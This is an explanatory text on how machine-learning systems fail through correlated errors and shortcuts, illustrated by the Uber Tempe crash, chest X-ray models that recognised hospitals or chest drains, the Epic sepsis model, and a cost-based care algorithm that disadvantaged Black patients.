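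Correlated errors are more harmful in a set of safeguards, where one success is enough to prevent an accident. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangers get past both. If they miss the same dangers, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

Errors can also cancel, as they did in the correction cascade before the repair. Some runs with errors then still end correctly, so the final answer may be right more than 60% of the time. Numerical errors add up to a larger total when they all point in the same direction. Ten steps that each add 1 too much leave the total 10 too high. If each step is instead off by 1 in a random direction, the typical error in the total is √10, or about 3.2.

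### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

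The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal of objects in that class. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane aimed to continue along that lane. The car then planned its own movements around the predicted paths.

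Whenever an object's classification changed, the system ignored its previous positions. It also gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
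| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
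| 0.02 | No change recorded | No change recorded | Operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

The car slowed a little before the impact, but only because it had planned a right turn at the next junction.

The system detected the woman early, when she was about 350 feet away. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the system stopped using her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. When a classification lasted long enough for the system to use new positions, it also assigned her the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane and predicted that she would travel along it. The classification errors therefore led to errors in her predicted path, and the system did not identify a need to brake until she was almost in front of the car.

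### The crosswalk and the braking delay

Even if the software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk, and the nearest one was 380 feet away. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

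In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. If the first explanation is right, the software was relying on location to classify objects, which would be a shortcut.

Uber could have anticipated the problem. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The company trained its operators for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but left such crossings out of the software's list of goals.

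Once the system detected an emergency, it waited for one second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Braking was also limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within these limits from the moment the system detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed only to about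 35 mph. The system had already lost more time by failing to predict her path than it lost during the delay.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to handle pedestrians, 43 mph. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

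### Failures of supervision and management

The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down at the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up about one second before it. The investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

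The NTSB identified the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also concluded that long periods of distraction are a typical result of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system because it rarely fails. On this view, a more reliable system can be harder to supervise because the operator sees fewer failures.

Uber's management made such a lapse more likely. In the autumn of 2017, the company went from two operators per car to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

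The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also lists the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It expected an experimental system to make errors and criticized Uber for not managing them. The NTSB does not assign blame, so its distinction between a probable cause and contributing factors does not measure how much each failure mattered.

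The software and the operator were not independent safeguards. Uber's engineers could accept a braking delay because they expected the operator to act, and the operator could look away because the car usually drove itself. Multiplying their separate failure rates would therefore have led Uber to underestimate the risk. Testing the software alone would also have missed the operator's behaviour, which changed with the software's reliability.

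After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. It also removed the delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. But the simulation used a later version of the whole system, so it doesn't show how much each change helped. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph.

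### Designing a system around components that err

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the premise that learned components have significant error rates, because their sensors miss things and their training is statistical. It describes a typical self-driving system in which eight computer-vision components send their results to modules that combine them and may also be learned. Other components then plan the car's path. Engineers have to design the later components to handle errors from the earlier ones.

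A component should therefore pass on a well-calibrated estimate of its uncertainty with its answer, so that the planner can respond cautiously. If the car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down while it gathers more information. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should leave a wide margin. The software in Tempe did nearly the opposite by assuming that objects it could not identify would stay still.

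The National Academies also recommend dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk, and setting an accuracy target for each one. Training for the best average result can reduce accuracy in rare situations, even when errors in them are especially dangerous. A separate team should collect the test data and decide what it must cover, so that the developers' assumptions don't determine both the system and its test. Under this approach, a team whose scenarios included people crossing away from crosswalks could have tested Uber's software for the missing goal before the crash.

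Engineers should also test for shortcuts, for instance by changing the backgrounds of test images. Similar changes to the training images can prevent a model from learning a shortcut.

Adding more detectors doesn't fully solve the problem, because they can also be wrong. A car designed for daylight and good weather needs a way to recognise unsuitable conditions. If it uses a learned model for this, that model's errors become another source of risk. A detector for unfamiliar objects is also hard to test, because engineers can only use objects they have already thought of, and they can't check before deployment whether these resemble the ones it will meet on the road. The National Academies conclude that current learned components don't meet safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

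## 2016 to 2020: image models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

By 2018, developers were claiming that neural networks could read some medical images as well as experts. Several studies then found that some networks relied on cues like the hypothetical scanner mark, including metal tokens and treatment tubes.

### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested whether a network that detects pneumonia would work at hospitals that had not supplied its training images (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). To their knowledge, nobody had tested this for any network that reads X-rays. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Their research model reproduced CheXNet, a well-known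 pneumonia detector from 2017, and they simulated the screening task.

The researchers trained one version on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing.

| Training images | AUROC at NIH | AUROC at Mount Sinai | AUROC on both together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
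| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both single-hospital models did worse at the other hospital than at their own. Their scores in Indiana were also lower, but the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so these differences could have been due to chance.

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two together, but no more than 0.805 at either one alone. This happened because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUROC of 0.861, which a rough calculation from the published figures reproduces. If one sick and one healthy patient are picked at random from the combined test, the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH about 74% of the time. Both come from the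 same hospital about 24% of the time, and each of these ties counts as half, which gives 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86.

The inflated score would have misled anyone planning to use the model for screening. At a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test and 77% in Indiana. It still had the highest AUROC of the three models in Indiana, although the margins of error overlap. Pooling the hospitals' data made the internal test much too optimistic, but there is no sign that it made the model worse at a new site.

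### How the network could tell the hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 95.6% of the Indiana images. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image compression may have left traces across the whole picture.

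This shows that a network can recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia models did so. To test whether they had, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
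|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the models did on images from those two hospitals, which is good evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. The Indiana scores fell as the imbalance grew, but there were so few cases that the margins of error overlap. The drop in performance at a new hospital is therefore less certain than the inflated scores at the original two.

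The hospital was a confounder because it influenced both the image's appearance and the recorded diagnosis. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many of them too unstable to travel to the X-ray room. Its pneumonia labels were also broader, because the labelling software applied them whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Some COVID-19 models from 2020 onwards had a similar problem.

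Training and using a model at a single hospital may not remove the confounder. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department stored its images with the colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could have used the department as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images by hand.

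### The horse classifier and the source tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a small tag in the corner naming their source. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) found that one classifier relied mainly on this tag to recognise horses. The classifier scored well on the test pictures because they came from the same collection and had the same tags.

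The researchers compared this classifier, which used an older method called Fisher vectors, with a deep neural network. Both were research models. To see what each one relied on, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output score among the pixels of the picture:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Here f(x) is the score for "horse", and Rₚ is the part of that score assigned to pixel p. Plotting Rₚ for every pixel gives a heat map. For the neural network, the map highlighted the horse and its rider, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner.

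Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures because a heat map alone doesn't prove that a model depends on a feature. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" but barely affected the neural network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the original Clever Hans failed a similar test because he could not answer without seeing a human face.

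Looking at heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also wrote a program to group similar ones. The groups revealed four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The program also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain blue padding that software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they checked the heat maps by eye.

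The tag was easy to see on a heat map because it occupied a distinct part of the image. A shortcut that covers the whole image, like the traces of the hospital in the X-rays, would be harder to spot. *Mask of Truth* covered different parts of medical images and found that networks could still use irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. It also warns that in photographs of the eye, a network could focus on the right region but use the wrong feature within it.

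### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested whether these drains affected a network's performance. They used the NIH images and a copy of CheXNet that Zech had made available, so the network they tested was also a research model.

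A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the collapsed-lung images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

The patients with drains had already been diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed it because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The relevant score for a hospital that wanted to detect new cases in its emergency department would have been 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned that a regulator might approve such a model based on its overall score.

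A collapsed lung leads to treatment with a drain, which then appears in the image, so the drain is not a confounder. External validation might not reveal the problem, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains. A model that looks for drains could do well there, much as the asthma rule would have. Zech and colleagues had already pointed out that shortcuts reflecting common medical practice "may even generalize well" but have little clinical use.

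The lower score without drains does not by itself prove that the network relied on them, because collapsed lungs without drains may be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found such a gap in a hip-fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994, which detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The labels also complicate the comparison. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that software took the NIH labels from written reports, and that some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. If the lung had already re-expanded in such an image, the drain would be better evidence for the label than the lung itself.

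Later research strengthens the case that networks use the drain. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax detectors performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested whether this was because drains were more common in images of one sex. In CheXpert, a second public collection, the performance gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001) but not when the researchers balanced the drains (p > 0.1). The paper concludes that the shortcut caused a large part of the gap, although a non-significant result can't show that the gap had disappeared.

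Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the problem automatically, using a program that grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group where the network made few errors, and in 17% of those in the group where it made many. The method was less useful on a collection of bone X-rays, where the groups did not clearly separate the types of case that the network handled well from those it handled badly.

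Developers now often build several medical tools on one pre-trained network, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did on a small scale by reusing Zech's copy. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the shared network can spread to all of these tools. This error propagation would tend to make the tools fail on the same patients.

### Ink marks and rulers in photographs of skin

A network trained on photographs of skin could come to rely on surgical ink and rulers as shortcuts for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If doctors mainly mark or measure the moles that worry them, ink and rulers will appear more often in pictures of melanoma. To isolate the effect of a mark, researchers can compare the network's answers on two pictures of the same mole, one with the mark and one without. Comparing different moles would not isolate the effect, because the marked ones may also look more suspicious.

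Some researchers exclude such images instead. *Deep learning-level melanoma detection by interpretable machine learning and imaging biomarker cues* reduced a collection of 668 images to 349 by removing those with hair, surgical ink or other features that interfered with its measurements. Its results on the remaining images can't show how ink would affect a network in a clinic. The question also matters for commercial products. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial network in Australian primary care clinics.

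### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. Any feature that improves the answers lowers the loss, whether or not it is real evidence. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a network trained to tell classes apart can use any feature that is sufficient to do so, without learning what the objects are like. It may classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant, or describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

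A network's design affects which shortcuts it can learn. The network that separated stars from moons by their position had a simple design that gave each pixel its own weights. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which searches for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used that shortcut.

An X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, so the pooled pneumonia model could reduce its loss by using the hospital to help predict the labels. This is enough to explain why it did so. But networks also use spurious features when the real feature would always give the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*.

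They studied tasks that should be easy. The real feature always determines the answer, and its distribution is the same in training and in use. The spurious feature has only two values in training and, within each class, is unrelated to how easy the example is. The model also receives the two features as separate inputs, so it doesn't have to disentangle them. The researchers still found two reasons why a model might rely on the spurious feature, which they called geometric and statistical skews.

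### Geometric skew: exceptions are easier to fit

The scanner mark can illustrate the geometric skew. Suppose that x measures the evidence in the lungs and is positive for every sick patient and negative for every healthy one. Let m be +1 if the image has the mark and −1 if it doesn't. A linear classifier gives each patient the score

w·x + s·m

and predicts pneumonia if the score is positive. Nagarajan and colleagues first considered the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that put every training patient on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

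Most sick patients have the mark, and the hardest case in this large group has x = 0.2. The few sick patients without the mark include no case that hard, and their lowest value is x = 1. The healthy patients are a mirror image. The classifier could use the lungs alone or combine them with the mark:

| | Lungs only | Lungs and mark |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the lungs, w | 5 | 1.67 |
| Weight on the mark, s | 0 | 0.67 |
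| Size of the weights, w² + s² | 25 | 3.2 |
| Score of the hardest sick patient with the mark | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the hardest sick patient without the mark | 5 | 1 |
| Score of a new sick patient with x = 0.2 and no mark | 1 | −0.33 |

Both classifiers classify every training patient correctly, but the max-margin rule chooses the one that uses the mark because its weights are smaller. Most of the difficult cases can be classified using the mark, so this classifier needs only enough weight on the lungs to classify the exceptions. It then misclassifies the new patient.

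The result depends on the exceptions being easier to classify. If the hardest case had the same value of x in both groups, the max-margin classifier would ignore the mark, however strongly it correlated with pneumonia. On datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needed larger weights as the number of training examples grew. They suspected that larger groups contain more of the rare, difficult cases, but did not prove it.

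Their theorem gives limits on the weight of a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1:

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1

Here r is the size of the weights needed to classify the exceptions alone using only the real feature, divided by the size needed to classify everyone using only that feature. In the example, r is 1/5, so s must be between about 0.11 and 4, and it is actually 0.67. As the exceptions become rarer, r tends towards 0 and the lower limit on s rises towards 1. Reversing the spurious feature then changes a patient's score by about 2, enough to turn 1 into −1.

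### Statistical skew: training stops too early

A model can also rely on the mark when the groups are equally difficult. Suppose x is +1 for every sick patient and −1 for every healthy one, and the mark matches the diagnosis in 90% of cases. The max-margin classifier would give the mark no weight. But networks usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, and developers stop training after a limited time.

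At the first training step, every patient has about the same influence on the weights. The lungs match the diagnosis in every patient, while the mark matches it in 90% and contradicts it in 10%, so the mark's weight grows 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as much as the lungs' weight. If the mark matches the diagnosis in a share p of cases, the ratio is 2p − 1, which is zero when the mark is uninformative (p = 0.5).

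Later steps reduce the model's relative reliance on the mark, but they become smaller as the loss falls. With an exponential loss, which Nagarajan and colleagues used in their proof, the weight on the mark in this example levels off at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1. The weight on the lungs keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. Halving the relative reliance on the mark therefore requires squaring the training time, for instance from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

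In this example, the model would still be right about a sick patient without the mark because it gives more weight to the lungs. It could be wrong if the lungs gave weaker evidence than in training or if the mark became more prominent.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images. They added a spurious feature that matched the class in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder cases, so only the frequencies changed. The networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature.

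The theorems apply only to linear classifiers on these easy tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues found similar failures in neural networks, but expected other causes to matter in more complicated tasks. They left open whether a single remedy could address all the causes.

### Predicting beer and beans from knee X-rays

In December 2024, researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, published a deliberately absurd demonstration. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public research collection. Nobody proposed using the networks on patients.

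ZME Science reported that the networks were 73% accurate at predicting who avoided beer and 63% accurate for beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the same figures as AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.63. If 73% of the patients drank beer, a model could be 73% accurate by giving the same answer for everyone, whereas an AUROC of 0.73 means that the X-rays contained some information about who avoided beer.

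The researchers attributed this to cues such as the clinic and the make of the scanner. Networks could identify the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%, ZME Science reported. They could also predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove cues like these, the networks used other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts "marginally successful".

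Heat maps were not a reliable safeguard either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with maps that spuriously highlighted parts of the knee as important. A reader who trusted such a map might have looked there for a medical explanation.

The experiment used one collection of images and one fairly simple type of network, so it can't show how often shortcuts affect real diagnostic models. The researchers caution that showing a network can learn a cue, such as the year, does not prove that it uses that cue for another task.

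Some of the cues may also have been real features of the patients. Suppose 70% of the beer drinkers and 40% of the abstainers were men. A network that recognised only the patient's sex would then have an AUROC of 0.65 for beer drinking. It would be using a real difference in anatomy, and its predictions would work in any population where men were similarly overrepresented among beer drinkers, even though beer had no effect on the knee.

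## Since 2019: independent tests of systems already in use

Most of the X-ray studies tested research networks that hospitals were not using to treat patients. Commercial systems are harder to study because their makers usually keep the data and methods private. Since 2019, researchers have examined two products that American hospitals were already using, one to choose patients for extra care and one to warn of sepsis. Both had done well in earlier tests, but those tests judged the first by the cost of patients' care instead of how ill the patients were, and judged the timing of the second's warnings by when doctors responded to sepsis.

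### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who needs them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the use of one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital.

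The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed their diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, using cost as a proxy for illness. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so its comparison could not reveal a gap between cost and illness.

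Obermeyer and colleagues could look for such a gap because they had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results as well as their scores. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
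| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia, but their care cost about the same. A test that compared predicted and actual costs by race would have missed this difference in health.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately, but the hospital spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In an invented example where each condition costs $10,000 a year for white patients and $8,000 for Black patients, a prediction of $40,000 would be correct for both a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. More training data would not fix this, because the two patients do cost the same.

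Leaving out race did not prevent this, since the disparity was in the training target. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, give a similar example from parole decisions. An algorithm that ignores ethnic origin may still use the number of previous offences, which can reflect past bias in policing.

All the patients had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also contributed. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

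### Changing the target from cost to illness

To measure the effect of the choice of prediction target, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of input. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They then examined the 3% of held-out patients each model ranked highest.

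| Training target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected group accounted for about a quarter less of the spending. Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money might not prefer the model that predicts total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. Avoidable costs may therefore be a better target than total costs.

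The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses in the patients' records, whereas a working model would have to predict them, so 46.5% is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new model would achieve.

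The doctors who reviewed the scores also received other information about each patient, but the algorithm's error passed into the enrolment decisions almost unchanged. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

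The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They began working together on an improved version, which they hoped to include in a future release.

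A count of chronic conditions is also a label proxy. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count may miss illnesses in patients with poor access to care. If it missed more illnesses among Black patients, the study underestimated the disparity, and a model trained on the new target would retain part of it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018, Epic Systems released a model to warn staff which patients were at risk, with each patient's score recalculated every 15 minutes. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's medical-records software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that 170 customers, representing hundreds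 of hospitals, were using the sepsis model.

Epic had developed and validated its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, both in its own documents and jointly with researchers from other health systems.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. The hospital's system raised an alert when a score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic suggested.

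| | Stays with sepsis | Stays without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. In 660 of the 843 cases that the model caught, doctors gave timely antibiotics anyway. An alert could have led to earlier treatment only in the other 183, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

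Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that should come before use. It also said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, which suited a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk across all thresholds. Refitting the model to Michigan's patients might have improved that ranking.

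Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that its customers could see the formula, the inputs and the accuracy figures. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director said that another hospital, MetroHealth in Cleveland, had given antibiotics to sepsis patients in its emergency department almost an hour sooner, and that those patients had shorter stays and lived longer. This is the vendor's account, but a model with a modest AUROC could have such an effect if its alerts led staff to act faster.

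Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the difference in AUROC to how Epic had defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore trained to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh did not think Epic had made an error in its calculations. His team used a definition closer to the government's and removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

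### How a doctor's order becomes a predictor

The model used about 50 inputs, including medication orders. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model receives the orders and raises its score at 2:15 p.m. At 5 p.m., the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that compares the time of the score with the time of the 5 p.m. diagnosis would count the score as a warning almost three hours early, even though the doctor had suspected the infection before the score rose.

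Infection causes symptoms, which lead a doctor to suspect sepsis and place an order. The order is therefore real evidence of sepsis and should predict it at other hospitals too. But like the chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs, it appears because a doctor has already noticed the illness. External validation can miss this problem if it counts scores from after the order.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes another Michigan team's study of how much the timing mattered. The team studied 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated the model's AUROC using scores from different parts of the stay.

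| Scores included in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

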